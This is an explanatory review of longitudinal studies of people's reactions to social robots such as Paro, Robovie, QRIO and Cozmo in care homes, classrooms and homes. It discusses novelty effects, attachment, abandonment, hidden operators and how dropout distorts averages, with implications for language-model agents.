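# Long-run human reactions to social robots in care homes and classrooms, and what they predict for language-model agents

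## What a social robot is and how reactions over time are studied

A social robot is a robot built mainly to interact with people through speech, gesture, touch or expression. Companies began selling them around 2000, and care homes and schools soon began using some of them. Many of the researchers who studied the robots there observed only a first meeting, and first meetings tend to go well. A smaller group stayed for weeks or months and recorded whether people kept talking to the robot, grew fond of it, or stopped using it.

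Nearly all the robots in those longer studies had a fixed stock of behaviours and sentences. Newer robots, toys and voice assistants can hold an open conversation because a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates what they say. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), on robots in public places, points out that much of the research on deployed robots predates this change and that little of it follows the same people across encounters. Wang and Xu (2026), reviewing language models in robotics, likewise found few systematic studies of how the models affect the people who use the robots. Most of the evidence on long-run reactions therefore still comes from older robots. How far it applies to newer machines depends on what the older ones could do and how researchers studied the people around them.

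### The machines

Paro is a robot pet shaped like a baby harp seal. Sensors under its fur detect stroking and blows, and others detect light, sound and whether someone is holding it. It moves its head, flippers and eyelids, cries like a seal and responds to its name, but it does not converse. The controlled trials in care homes looked for effects on mood and agitation, and most of them used Paro.

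AIBO is a robot dog that Sony launched in 1999, discontinued in 2006 and released in a new version in 2018. It has a camera, microphones and touch sensors. It walks, chases a ball and obeys some spoken commands, but it does not talk. Cozmo is a children's toy that Kühne, Peter and colleagues (2024) describe as a small bulldozer-like robot. Its face is a screen that shows expressions such as joy and anger. It drives about by itself, recognises faces, makes speech-like sounds and plays ready-made games, but only while connected to a phone or tablet.

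The humanoids can speak. NAO, about 58 centimetres tall, walks on two legs and has cameras, microphones and touch sensors. Pepper, from the same French manufacturer, is about twice that height, rolls on wheels and carries a tablet on its chest. Both normally recognise phrases from a prepared list and reply with prepared sentences. Robovie, a Japanese research robot, has a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base, with cameras, touch sensors and distance sensors. In its school trials it spoke short scripted phrases and could greet children by name because they wore radio tags. QRIO, a two-legged prototype that Sony never sold, was about NAO's size and could walk and dance. It could also speak, but with toddlers in an American nursery it mostly moved and made sounds.

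### One request, two kinds of machine

Suppose a care-home resident says to the robot in the lounge, "When is my daughter coming?"

In a scripted robot, speech-recognition software turns speech into text, often by picking the closest match from a limited set of expected phrases. A program then compares the text with its rules. If a programmer has written a rule for questions about visits, the robot looks up the calendar or speaks a stored sentence. Otherwise, it gives a default reply, such as an apology and an offer to play music. The robot speaks through a speech synthesiser or plays a recording. In principle, a developer could list everything the robot can say.

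A language-model agent also starts with speech recognition, but the recogniser accepts any wording. The software combines the resident's words with the developer's instructions, the recent conversation and sometimes stored notes about the resident, and passes them to the model. The model generates a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before, and a synthesiser speaks it. Some newer systems replace these three steps with a single model that takes in and produces sound. The reply will probably be fluent and kind, but it may include the claim that the daughter is coming this afternoon, even if the model has no access to a calendar and nobody has arranged a visit.

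A scripted robot runs out of things to say, and its users notice. A language-model agent avoids this problem, but residents hear sentences that no person has checked.

### What researchers measure

The *novelty effect* is a reaction to a thing's newness that fades as people get used to it. It is strongest just after the thing arrives, but according to *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), it is also strong just after someone modifies the system, so a software update in the middle of a study can trigger it again. In the *mere-exposure effect*, by contrast, people come to like a thing more because it has become familiar. In *Long term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), Maartje de Graaf, Somaya Ben Allouch and Jan van Dijk found that users' ratings of a robot dropped at first and rose again with longer use, and they interpreted the later rise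 as mere exposure. Because both effects are changes over time, a researcher needs at least two measurements to detect either one, and at least three to see a fall followed by a rise.

Interest is the easiest reaction to count. Some robots log when someone switches them on or touches them. These logs are complete and easy to collect, but they do not record who used the robot or why, and in a care home the user may well have been a member of staff. Video coding gives more detail. Researchers film sessions, and coders mark each time a person looks at, touches or speaks to the robot. This is slow, but it suits toddlers and people with advanced dementia, who cannot fill in a questionnaire.

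*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human mental capacities to something that is not human. Kühne and colleagues list the abilities to think, feel, perceive, desire and choose. Researchers measure it with questionnaires and interviews, or infer it from behaviour, such as a child apologising to the robot. The answers depend on the question. Kühne and colleagues describe a study by Michaelis and Mutlu in which twelve children aged 10 to 12 took a small reading robot home for two weeks. The number who attributed emotions and personality to it rose from two to nine, while the number who described it as aware or alive fell from twelve to eight. With only twelve children, each interviewed twice, the study supports little more than the conclusion that "anthropomorphism" covers several beliefs, which need not change together.

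*Attachment* is an emotional bond that people show by seeking the robot out, caring for it or being distressed at its loss. Most studies assess it through interviews, for example by asking people whether they would miss the robot. Their answers are weaker evidence than what they do when someone takes the robot away, because they are predicting their own feelings and talking to the researcher who brought the robot.

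*Abandonment* is the lasting end of a robot's use, whether the user, the staff or the institution decides to stop. Researchers detect it from logs that show no further use, or by returning to the site. It is easy to miss because many studies end, and the researchers take the robot away, before anyone has had time to give it up.

### The hidden operator

In many studies, a hidden person remotely controls some or all of what the robot does, a method researchers usually call "Wizard of Oz". The operator might listen through the robot's microphone and choose its next sentence, or steer it as it walks, while participants believe the robot acts by itself. Researchers do this because speech recognition fails in noisy rooms, especially with children, and because it lets them try out a robot that nobody can build yet.

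Rudenko, Rudenko and colleagues (2024), in *The Child Factor in Child–Robot Interaction*, recorded how the robot was operated in each of nearly 70 child-robot studies. In roughly a quarter of them, a hidden person controlled the robot, and several others mixed remote and autonomous operation. Among the best-known long studies, Robovie worked autonomously in its Japanese schools, while QRIO's time with the toddlers counts as remote operation.

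A study with a remotely operated robot can show how people treat a machine that they believe is autonomous and that responds sensibly. It cannot show that the robot would have kept their interest on its own, because the operator supplied the timing and the understanding of the situation. When toddlers stay friendly with such a robot for months, the operator is partly responsible. Language-model agents can now supply much of the conversation that operators used to supply, so in conversation they may resemble an older robot with a hidden operator more closely than an older autonomous robot with forty sentences. The resemblance does not extend to the rest of the operator's job, such as noticing that a child is about to cry.

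### How long is "long-term"?

Definitions of a "long-term" interaction vary considerably. Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term interactions with social robots*, reviewed 120 studies from 2003 to 2023 and counted a study as long-term if the same users had more than three sessions across three consecutive days. That threshold lets a reviewer include many studies, but a study can meet it in under a week. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) defines an interaction as long-term once it has continued past the point where the novelty effect fades. This definition is more useful for judging evidence but harder to apply, because nobody knows in advance how long the novelty effect will last.

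In the 2000s, roboticists had a rule of thumb called the "10-hour barrier": people lose interest in an interactive robot after about ten hours of total contact. The figure summarized experience with the robots of the time and was never a measured constant. The rule counts hours of contact rather than calendar time, and few studies have included many hours. Nearly half of the studies that Rudenko and colleagues tabulated consisted of a single session of 25 minutes at most. Only three reached ten hours: one of 10 hours with NAO, one of 16 with Robovie and one of 37.5 with QRIO. These totals are the time each robot spent with a group. Robovie's 16 hours were shared among 37 children, so most of them interacted with it for far less time.

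A two-week study falls short on both counts. Half an hour on each of ten school days gives only five hours with the robot, and two weeks can fall entirely within the novelty period, which lasted about two months in the home study described below. If children are as keen on day fourteen as on day one, they may have formed a lasting interest, or the novelty may not have worn off yet. If their interest has dropped by then, they may be starting to abandon the robot or settling into routine use. Researchers need later measurements to distinguish between these possibilities.

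### Two models of change over time

*A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2018) divides the acceptance of a machine into six phases. The researchers tested the framework in Dutch homes with Karotz, a 30-centimetre plastic rabbit that took voice commands, moved its ears and read out news, weather and reminders. They scheduled one round of interviews for when they expected each phase to start.

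| Phase | What the user does | Interview, relative to the robot's arrival | People interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Gathers information, imagines life with the robot | 2 weeks before | 21 |
| Encounter | Meets the robot, compares it with expectations | Day of arrival | 21 |
| Adoption | Tries it out at home, decides whether to start using it | 2 weeks after | 18 |
| Adaptation | Changes its settings, finds its limits | 1 month after | 17 |
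| Integration | Uses it routinely and stops noticing it | 2 months after | 13 |
| Identification | Treats it as something personal, may become attached | 6 months after | 7 |

The researchers coded everything people said by topic. Remarks about exploring the robot fell from 21% of the total at two weeks to 1% at six months, while remarks about being used to it rose from 2% to 22%. The novelty had gone by two months, but most participants had not settled into sustained use, so the researchers concluded that losing novelty and forming a habit are separate processes. Some people became bored as the robot grew familiar, while others said they would miss it. Remarks about emotional attachment made up 2% or less of the total in every earlier round and 8% in the last.

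Two-thirds of the participants had left by six months, as the last column of the table shows. De Graaf and colleagues note that the people who rejected the robot had already left by the two-month round, which made the remaining group more positive. Average fondness can therefore rise even if nobody grows fonder of the robot. The support for the six phases is also weaker than it looks, because the interviewers' questions depended in part on the phase that people were supposed to be in. The model is most useful as a vocabulary for describing reactions, and de Graaf and colleagues allow that phases can overlap, repeat or end early when someone gives up.

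The second model covers only anthropomorphism. *The Dynamics of Anthropomorphism in Robotics* (Lemaignan, Fink and Dillenbourg, 2014) describes a curve with three stages. During *initialisation*, which lasts from seconds to a few hours, people treat the robot as more and more humanlike, until this peaks along with the novelty effect. During *familiarisation*, over several days, they learn to predict what the robot will do, its apparent complexity vanishes, and they see it more as a tool. During *stabilisation*, the level of anthropomorphism settles, sometimes at zero and sometimes well above. Unexpected behaviour can raise the level again for a while if it looks intentional, as when a robot suddenly takes a new route across the room, but may lower it if it looks like a fault.

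People's first reactions to a robot are a poor guide to their later ones. Lemaignan, Fink and colleagues note in *The Cognitive Correlates of Anthropomorphism* that people have shown lasting anthropomorphism toward robot vacuum cleaners and toward military robots, which soldiers named and wanted repaired instead of replaced. An attractive humanoid robot can raise expectations that it then fails to meet, leading people to stop using it.

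In this model, the fall happens because people learn to predict the robot, which matters for language-model agents because their sentences keep changing. But the curve is a sketch without units, based on a literature review, a field study of vacuum cleaners and two unfinished experiments with children, and the researchers who proposed it call their psychological explanation speculative. Kühne and colleagues add that the lengths of the stages are vague and that people's standards may shift as well. For example, a face is enough to make a robot seem humanlike on the first day, but a month later its owner may expect it to remember earlier conversations. They questioned children about the robot Cozmo six times over several months, in one of the few studies to check the shape of the curve against data.

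## What observers saw over months in classrooms and care homes

Researchers first documented fading interest in a robot by counting who came to see it in the corridor of a Japanese school in the early 2000s. This method is cruder than questioning the same children six times.

### Robovie at break time

Takayuki Kanda and colleagues placed two identical Robovie robots near the classrooms of an elementary school for two weeks, hoping to motivate children to learn English. The robots greeted children, shook hands and sang, using simple English phrases. Children could visit during breaks, and radio tags in their nameplates let the robots record who came. In the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Robot Companions* (2005), from the British artificial intelligence society SSAISB, Kanda and Hiroshi Ishiguro describe what 109 sixth-graders, aged 11 and 12, did over nine school days.

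On the first day, children crowded round the robots, pushed each other aside to get in front and spoke to them loudly. The crowd then shrank, but for the rest of the first week somebody was nearly always with a robot. In the second week the robots began to stand alone, and near the end they had no visitors half the time. The children who still came played in much the same way as before.

Kanda's team blamed raised expectations. They thought the humanoid robot's novelty made children want far more communication than it could provide, and that the crowds overwhelmed its limited abilities. The team expected this problem to shrink as robots became common. The explanation is plausible, but the trial could not test it because no group of children met the robots with lower expectations. Children may also have left because they had seen everything the robots did, or because many of them knew little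 English.

The drop in visits may also have affected how much the children learned. Those who spent more time with the robots in the second week improved more in English, while time spent in the first week made no difference. But the gains were small, and the children who kept coming may have been those who most wanted to learn.

The team then redesigned Robovie to hold attention longer and put one robot in a single fifth-grade classroom for two months. The 37 pupils, aged 10 and 11, could play with it for half an hour after lunch on 32 days. The robot followed three design principles set out in *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School* (Kanda, Sato and colleagues, 2007): it called children by name, appeared to develop as they got to know it, and confided in those who spent the most time with it.

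Robovie's program released more behaviours as a child's recorded time with the robot grew, so the robot seemed to the child to be learning, although it was not. It had 100 behaviours, of which 70 were ways of playing or talking with people and the rest were idle gestures and moving about. A child who had never played with it saw ten behaviours at most, while a child with more than 180 minutes could see all of them.

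The program also released Robovie's personal remarks according to how long a child had spent with it. After 120 minutes, Robovie could say that it liked chattering, and after 180 that it disliked the cold. After 420 minutes it could say that it liked the class teacher, and after 540 that it supported the Hanshin Tigers, a baseball team. To hear the remark about the Tigers, a child had to spend the equivalent of 18 full lunch breaks with the robot, out of the 32 available.

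Someone was almost always with the robot for the first two weeks, twice as long as it had stayed this busy in the corridor. From the third week to the seventh, about ten children came each day, but the number gradually fell and the robot spent more time alone. The robot first told children secrets in the fourth week, and hearing them became popular. One girl told a friend that the robot would tell you a secret if you played with it for long enough. Another child, who had already heard the secrets, passed them on to a classmate whom the robot had refused to tell. New behaviours also drew attention, especially one in which the robot said it couldn't see if someone covered its eyes.

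At the start of the eighth week, the teacher announced that Robovie would leave at the end of the ninth. More children then gathered around it, but the number who played with it did not rise. The children listed its secrets on the blackboard.

The second published assessment of this trial is more favorable than the first. In the SSAISB volume, Kanda and Ishiguro wrote that the robot interacted actively with the class for a few weeks and maintained long-term relationships with some of the children for two months. Two years later, Kanda and colleagues wrote that it had continued interacting with many children for the whole two months. The weekly observations fit the earlier, more modest wording better.

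The redesign probably helped, but the trials also differed in other ways. The classroom robot served one class instead of three, stood in the children's own room and was not there to teach English. The children also collected and traded the secrets, much as they might have collected cards, so the secrets may have held their attention for reasons that had little to do with a relationship with the robot. A robot eventually runs out of secrets to tell. Kanda and Ishiguro recommended adding more content, but observed that this was becoming an art rather than engineering.

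### QRIO and the toddlers

The best evidence about why interest fades comes from a nursery at the University of California, San Diego. Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007) report in *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center* on 45 sessions with QRIO between March and July 2005, averaging 50 minutes each. The class had about a dozen children, none older than two at the start. QRIO stayed in one of three play areas and the children moved freely between them, so a bored child could walk away.

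The researchers picked 15 sessions at random and showed the videos to five students who did not know the purpose of the study. As they watched, the students turned a dial to rate the quality of the interaction. Their ratings agreed well once smoothed over about five minutes, with a correlation of 0.80. The researchers also recorded how often and where the children touched the robot.

During the first 27 sessions, QRIO used its full range of behaviours and the ratings rose steadily. At first it hardly seemed to notice the children. When the operator made it wave at a child, the child had usually gone by the time the arm moved. From session 11 onwards, QRIO giggled as soon as someone touched its head. This one rule showed the children that the robot was responding to them, and many of their exchanges with it began this way for the rest of the study.

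For the next 15 sessions, the researchers made QRIO predictable, and the ratings fell steeply. In the first six of these sessions, it danced to the same song 20 times in a row, with ten seconds of silence before each repeat. It performed an expensively choreographed dance in three of the six and moved in response to motion in front of its cameras in the other three. The ratings dropped within each session, mostly in the first few minutes, and also from one session to the next. The type of dance made no detectable difference. In the remaining nine sessions, the operator tried to raise the ratings by choosing when each dance began and ended, but this didn't work.

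For the last three sessions the researchers restored the full range of behaviours, and the ratings returned to their earlier level. The number of touches also rose, fell and rose again.

Psychologists call this a reversal design, in which an experimenter changes one condition, then changes it back, and looks for behaviour that follows both changes. The toddlers' interest grew over more than 22 hours of sessions, well past the supposed 10-hour barrier, and came back at the end for behaviours they had already seen for weeks. If they had simply tired of the robot after a certain number of hours, their interest should have kept falling or stayed low whatever the robot did. The change in the robot's behaviour can therefore explain the pattern and the passage of time cannot, a conclusion that neither Robovie trial could support. The result also fits the model of Lemaignan and colleagues, in which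 a robot seems less humanlike as people learn to predict it.

It is harder to say exactly what drove the children away, because the researchers introduced predictability together with a much smaller repertoire and a song that may have been unpleasant in itself. The dance that responded to movement was less predictable than the recorded one but did no better, so a little variation within a single activity was apparently not enough. The recovery also covers only three sessions, too few to rule out a new novelty effect from the reprogramming.

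Tanaka and colleagues concluded that the children had come to treat QRIO more as a peer than as a toy. For comparison, the researchers had also provided a teddy bear and a lifeless robot that looked like QRIO. The children handled the lookalike roughly, but never QRIO. When QRIO's battery ran down and it lay on the floor, they put a blanket over it and said "night-night." By the end, they hugged QRIO more than the lookalike, even though the lookalike was lighter and easier to hold, and they never hugged the teddy bear. They had also begun to touch QRIO mainly on the hands and arms, as they did when they deliberately touched each other.

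The teachers encouraged some of this behavior. The researchers had advised them to tell the children not to worry when QRIO fell, because it had reflexes that protected it. The teachers instead taught the children to be careful with it, so they would not learn that pushing others over was acceptable. Children that young also develop social skills quickly, so five months of growth may account for part of the rise in the first 27 sessions, though not for the fall that followed. With only one class, nobody can separate the robot's effect from the effect of these particular teachers and children.

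A human operator, Fumihide Tanaka, sent QRIO a command about once every 141 seconds, or roughly 21 times in a 50-minute session, to suggest a direction or an action such as sitting, dancing or giggling. The researchers found that these commands did little more than vary what the robot did when idle, turn it towards the middle of the room and stop it from hitting things. They considered QRIO almost ready to work alone. But judging by the predictable sessions, children seem to need varied behaviour, so Tanaka was helping to supply what the study was testing. However, Tanaka also operated the robot in the last nine predictable sessions and could not raise the ratings. A human operator was therefore not enough to keep the toddlers interested when the robot had little to offer them.

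### Older pupils and scheduled lessons

Tanaka and colleagues chose to study toddlers partly because toddlers have no settled idea of what a robot should be able to do. Older children have clearer expectations, and the robots in two later studies disappointed some of them.

Serholt and Barendregt (2016), in *Robots Tutoring Children*, observed pupils in a Swedish primary school, where a legless NAO robot fixed to a large touchscreen table taught map reading. The trial ran for three and a half months, but the researchers analysed only three sessions per pupil, each 10 to 40 minutes long. Of the 43 participants, they included the 30, aged 10 to 13, who had done at least three sessions of the map task.

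The robot opened each session by greeting the pupil and asking whether they were ready. From the second session on, it also praised something the pupil had done well the last time. The researchers filmed the pupils' reactions to these remarks and checked for four signs of social engagement: looking at the robot's face, smiling, speaking and gesturing. They had told the pupils beforehand that the robot could not understand speech. Many still answered it, and one said, "I know you can't hear me, but I'm talking to you anyway."

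Over the three sessions, the pupils responded less to the robot's greeting on every measure, but their responses to its question fell only a little. They still looked at its face often when it praised them. Several asked the researcher whether the praise really depended on their performance. A few, mainly 13-year-olds, went from being very sociable to ignoring the robot completely. Serholt and Barendregt suspected that the robot had fallen short of what these pupils thought a robot should do.

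Small social responses can thus persist over a few meetings, but they may be weak evidence of interest. Serholt and Barendregt point out that people nod and say yes to a machine out of habit. These sessions took place during ordinary lessons, so a pupil who found the robot dull would normally have attended anyway.

Pupils aged 11 to 14 in an American school had a similar experience with Pepper. Gerald LeTendre and Raisa Gray of Penn State University left the robot in a class of 25 during a ten-week project on robots, with no technical team to improve its performance. They visited weekly, filmed the pupils with Pepper and interviewed them in groups. Koons (2023) describes in *Social robots leave students wanting, education researchers find* how the early excitement waned. Pepper could not shake hands or find its way across the open parts of the classroom, and pupils complained that it did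 not adapt what it said to the person it was talking to.

LeTendre suggested that a program like ChatGPT could greatly improve the robot's conversation. That would address the complaint about Pepper's speech but not its clumsiness. Although disappointed, the pupils stayed involved and treated the robot's faults as problems to solve. In *Social robots in a project-based learning environment* (2024), LeTendre and Gray credit the robot's initial novelty with drawing the class into the longer project. They also noticed that pupils tended to call Pepper "it" when discussing its programming and often "she" when discussing how it behaved in class. The study was exploratory and did not count how often pupils used the robot, so it cannot show how quickly interest fell or in how many pupils.

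Few studies of social robots last for months, as Ahtinen and Kaipainen (2020) noted in *Learning and Teaching Experiences with a Persuasive Social Robot in Primary School*, their report on four months of language lessons with a robot. The common belief that children tire of robots is therefore based largely on evidence from a handful of schools.

### Paro and cheaper robot pets

The longest observations come from care homes. In August 2003, Paro's developers, Takanori Shibata, Kazuyoshi Wada and colleagues, began taking it to a Japanese facility where older people stay for rehabilitation. They describe the first year in the same SSAISB proceedings as the Robovie trials. Paro lay in the middle of a table for about an hour on two days a week, with residents seated around it. Fourteen women aged 77 to 98 took part.

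Before and after the sessions, the women showed their mood by choosing one of seven drawn faces, numbered from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Eight of them gave usable data. Over five months, the average before a session ranged from 3.3 to 2.0, and the average afterwards was lower on all but one of the dates shown. The researchers single out one date on which the improvement was statistically significant. They concluded that the women had not lost interest and that the effect lasted for a year.

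The faces do not measure interest, however. A woman could find Paro less absorbing each month and still leave in a better mood after an hour in company, and no comparison group spent the same hour together without Paro. The evidence for lasting interest comes from what the staff and researchers noticed. Some residents took their seats before the session started, and others who usually stayed in their rooms came out to join in. So many people wanted to take part that the researchers added another Paro after three months. The residents named the robots Maru, Maro and Hana-chan.

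An 89-year-old woman, whom the researchers call Hanako, treated Paro like a child or grandchild. After 16 days in hospital, she told it that she had been lonely and had wanted to see it again. For a year, her mood scores improved after sessions, but she is a single case that the researchers chose to describe.

*Psychological and Social Effects of One Year Robot Assisted Activity* (Wada, Shibata and colleagues, 2005) and *A Progress Report of 3 Years Robot Therapy* (Wada, Shibata and Tanie, 2007) again found that the robots improved residents' moods. Both describe the same facility, so they add more time but not a second site.

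Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal diary data*, criticised the Paro study because researchers had decided when and for how long residents met the robot. In their own study, they prescribed no sessions and asked two staff members at each of two supported-living facilities to keep diaries for six months. The facilities had bought battery-powered cats and dogs called Joy for All, which cost about £100 each, compared with around £5,000 for Paro. One site had 64 residents, a cat and a dog, and later bought another cat. The other had 30 residents, day visitors and one cat, which people could use twice a week. Most residents had dementia or learning difficulties.

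In the first two or three months, staff wrote about organised sessions of one or two hours. By the third month they described the robots as present all day, and in the fourth and fifth months as part of normal life. Some residents asked for the robot animals or stroked them for hours. Others called them creepy, and one wanted to smash a robot. The researchers counted 45 remarks showing acceptance and 18 negative remarks, including a few about jealousy and several from people who thought the robots were a waste of time.

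The evidence from Bradwell and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that worries about a novelty effect were unwarranted. A robot cat left in the lounge was available all day, but nobody recorded how long anyone held it. The diaries did not identify residents, so the same few may have used the robots throughout while the others lost interest, or different residents may have taken turns.

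### Do children tire while residents do not?

These studies differ in much more than the age of the users, but taken at face value they suggest that schoolchildren lose interest in robots while some care-home residents stay attached for a year or more. A later controlled trial, which recorded steady engagement with Paro over ten weeks, is consistent with this.

| Robot and users | How people came to meet it | Evidence of interest | Change over time |
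|---|---|---|---|
| Two Robovies, 109 sixth-graders | Own choice at break | Visits recorded by radio tags | Fell after one week |
| One Robovie, 37 fifth-graders | Own choice at break | Visits recorded by radio tags | Fell from week three, more onlookers before it left |
| QRIO, about 12 toddlers | Own choice during sessions | Video ratings and touches | Rose, fell when predictable, recovered |
| NAO, 30 pupils | Scheduled individual lessons | Reactions to opening remarks | Fell slightly over three sessions |
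| Pepper, 25 pupils | Class project | Visits, videos and interviews | Early excitement waned |
| Paro, 14 older women | Scheduled group sessions | Mood and staff comments | No loss reported in a year |
| Robot cats and dog, two facilities | In the lounge or offered by staff | Staff diaries | Available for longer each day |

Supervision explains part of the contrast. The clearest declines come from the two Robovie trials, in which children could go and play elsewhere and radio tags recorded their absence. Paro's users sat around a table at a fixed hour with a robot in front of them. If Kanda's team had seated ten children around Robovie twice a week and asked about their mood, they might have found no decline either. The toddlers are the important exception, because they were free to leave and stayed for 27 sessions.

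How much people use a robot also depends on what else they could be doing. On rainy days, children who normally played outside played with Robovie instead, so it had more visitors. Shibata, Wada and colleagues described the institutions that received Paro as gloomy places with little conversation. Lasting use in a care home could therefore reflect a lack of alternatives as much as the robot's appeal. How often residents see a robot pet also depends on whether staff have time to bring it out.

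Memory loss is another possible explanation. If residents forget last week's session, the robot stays new to them. This probably contributes for some people with dementia, but it fits poorly with the best-described cases. Hanako remembered Paro after more than two weeks away, and residents who took their seats early seem to have known what was coming. Staff in the diary study, who had no memory problems, also grew fond of the robot pets, and one staff member was surprised to feel protective towards a robot cat.

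Danish research suggests that impairment may change what people prefer as well as what they remember. In *Therapeutic effects of dog visits in nursing homes for the elderly*, Thodberg, Sørensen and colleagues randomly assigned 100 residents to twice-weekly visits from a person who brought a dog, a Paro or a soft toy cat. During such visits, residents with more severe impairments preferred to interact with the animal, real or artificial, while the more able preferred the human visitor. None of the long observations tested the memory explanation directly by comparing how interest changed over time in residents with good and poor memories.

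Touch is the most interesting candidate, because people can keep stroking a robot after it has run out of new things to say. In the QRIO study, a simple formula based only on whether someone was touching the robot predicted the students' ratings almost as well as one student's ratings predicted another's. In the Japanese schools, Robovie's touch sensors worked reliably while its speech recognition did not. Paro does not invite conversation, so it can't disappoint people by failing to hold one.

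The toddlers ignored their teddy bear, so softness alone is not enough. An animal shape does not guarantee lasting interest either. Shibata and colleagues cite observations from a children's ward where AIBO made a strong first impression that did not last as a living animal's would have. Aarhus University reports that a dog held nursing-home residents' attention better than a robot seal or a toy cat did. The toddlers preferred a robot that giggled when touched, which suggests that contact works best when it gets a response, but no one has compared responsive and unresponsive versions of the same robot pet over a year.

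Selective reporting could also widen the gap between schools and care homes. Paro's developers ran the year-long study, reported moods for eight of the fourteen women and wrote a case history of one enthusiast. Developers do sometimes publish unflattering results, as Kanda's team did when it reported the hours its robot Robovie stood alone. But that team had a record of those hours, and neither care-home study reports a comparable one. The staff who kept the diaries wrote 35 entries in six months across two sites, and none in some weeks. Bradwell and colleagues suggest that staff may have been on leave, but the diaries would look the same if nobody had picked up the cat in those weeks.

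## What repeated surveys and usage logs show about interest over time

The staff diaries about robot cats could not show whether a few residents held the cat every day or many held it once. A panel study can show this because researchers question or record the same identified people several times and compare each person's later answers with their earlier ones. If average interest falls by half, a panel shows whether everyone became less interested or half the people lost interest entirely.

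The main studies of this kind took place in private homes, not in care homes or classrooms. People at home can use a robot when they like and stop when they like, so these studies are good evidence about whether people want to keep using one when nothing obliges them to. But they are poor evidence about how long a robot will stay in use in an institution, where a resident may use it only because a care worker brings it out and may lose it when that care worker leaves. They also can't show what happens when 37 children share one robot. The participants were volunteers who got their robots free, so, as de Graaf and colleagues acknowledge, they took little of the risk that a buyer takes.

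### Seventy rabbits

Between October 2012 and May 2013, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk placed 70 Karotz rabbits in homes for up to six months. They used questionnaires and interviews at six points. The 21 people whose interviews were used to test the six-phase model were part of this group. Karotz did not speak Dutch, so the people interviewed had to use English or German, which probably made the robot less appealing.

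*Long term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* reports that the reasons behind users' evaluations changed as those evaluations fell and then rose again. Before they had the robot, people thought mostly about whether they would be able to use it, drawing on their experience with other devices. Once they were using it, they cared more about whether it was useful, enjoyable and attractive, and about its social presence, the sense that somebody rather than something is in the room. A survey of people who have never lived with a robot may therefore miss much of what later decides whether they keep one.

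People also predicted their own feelings badly. The thesis *Living with robots* (de Graaf, 2015) reports that people first denied they would ever form a relationship with a robot, but after living with one, some acknowledged that they had.

In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017) asked people why they had refused or abandoned the Karotz robot. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over in the short term, but has to serve some purpose to keep them in the longer term. The interviews contain examples of both problems. On the first day, a 55-year-old woman had not managed to get the weather forecast from the robot. After six months, a 22-year-old student had tried most of its programs and found it boring, "more like a toy". Participants could already get most of what Karotz offered from a phone.

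The people who stayed gave a different account. At six months, most of those who mentioned benefits said they valued the robot's sociability more than its usefulness. A 27-year-old woman said she would regret not having it any more. This finding is compatible with the conclusion about purpose, because it comes largely from different people, who were describing what they liked about the robot rather than what it lacked. Perhaps a robot needs a practical use to survive the first months, after which its owners keep it partly out of fondness. Or perhaps the people who kept it were the kind who liked its sociable features from the start. Only seven people were interviewed at six months, too few to decide between these explanations.

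### How departures can make use appear to rise

The later rise in evaluations may owe something to the departure of people who disliked the robot. This effect can be surprisingly powerful, and it is easiest to see with minutes of use, because one identity connects the possible averages:

average use per recipient = share of recipients still using the robot × average use per remaining user

Suppose researchers give a robot to 100 households and record its use for six months. All the numbers in this table are invented.

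| Invented example | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households still using the robot | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Weekly minutes, average over households still using it | 30 | 42 | 60 |
| Weekly minutes, average over all 100 households | 30 | 21 | 12 |
| Weekly minutes, average over the 20 households that lasted to month 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In month 6, a fifth of the households use the robot for 60 minutes a week, which averages 12 minutes per recipient (0.20 × 60). From the same data, researchers could accurately report that use fell by 60% over six months, from 30 minutes per recipient to 12, or that use among current users doubled, from 30 minutes to 60.

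The bottom row shows that neither headline describes what any household did. In this example, 20 households use the robot for 60 minutes a week throughout, 30 use it for 30 minutes a week and stop after month 3, and 50 use it for 18 minutes a week and stop before then. No household's use rises, and the average among current users doubles only because the lighter users leave.

The first three rows would look the same if all 100 households had started at 30 minutes and the 20 keenest had gradually doubled their use. In that case, some people would have come to like the robot more. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers must trace the 20 remaining households' use back to the first month, which requires records that identify each household.

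Ratings are harder to interpret than minutes of use. A household that stops using its robot still counts as zero minutes in the average, but a person who leaves a study gives no rating. The average rating can therefore rise because people who disliked the robot left. The later rise in the Karotz evaluations is consistent with the mere-exposure explanation, but it does not establish that the same people came to like the robot more, as that explanation requires.

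Far fewer people may use a robot than receive one. In *Predicting Older Adults' Characteristics Using SARs Through Conversational Interaction* (2025), a study of socially assistive robots with 191 people aged 65 and over, only 40.8% actively interacted with the robot. If the others barely used it, average use among the active participants was nearly two and a half times the average for the whole group. A manager deciding whether to buy robots for everyone needs the whole-group average, while someone worried that a few people might come to depend on a robot needs the average for active participants and preferably the whole distribution.

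### Cozmo over eight weeks

Dropout hardly affects the results of the Dutch panel study of the toy robot Cozmo. Kühne and colleagues analysed answers from 342 children aged 8 and 9, and at least 326 of them answered in every round. Children filled in the questionnaires whether or not they still played with the robot, so the averages include those who lost interest.

Before receiving Cozmo, the children watched a 26-second video of it and answered the first questionnaire. They then got the robot and a tablet to run it, played for half an hour and answered again. They answered four more times at intervals of about two weeks, and nobody prompted them to play in between. Each time, they rated four statements from 1 to 5: that Cozmo does what it wants to do, can be happy and angry, knows that it is a robot, and can think for itself. The average of the four ratings was the measure of anthropomorphism.

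The researchers also used a statistical method that groups children with similar curves, and they settled on two groups. The group averages below come from their model.

| Average anthropomorphism (1 to 5) | After the video | After first play | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 342 children | 2.88 | 3.42 | 3.43 | 3.28 | 3.24 | 3.22 |
| Larger group, 266 children | 3.10 | 3.63 | 3.66 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
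| Smaller group, 76 children | 2.14 | 2.71 | 2.61 | 2.25 | 2.12 | 2.10 |

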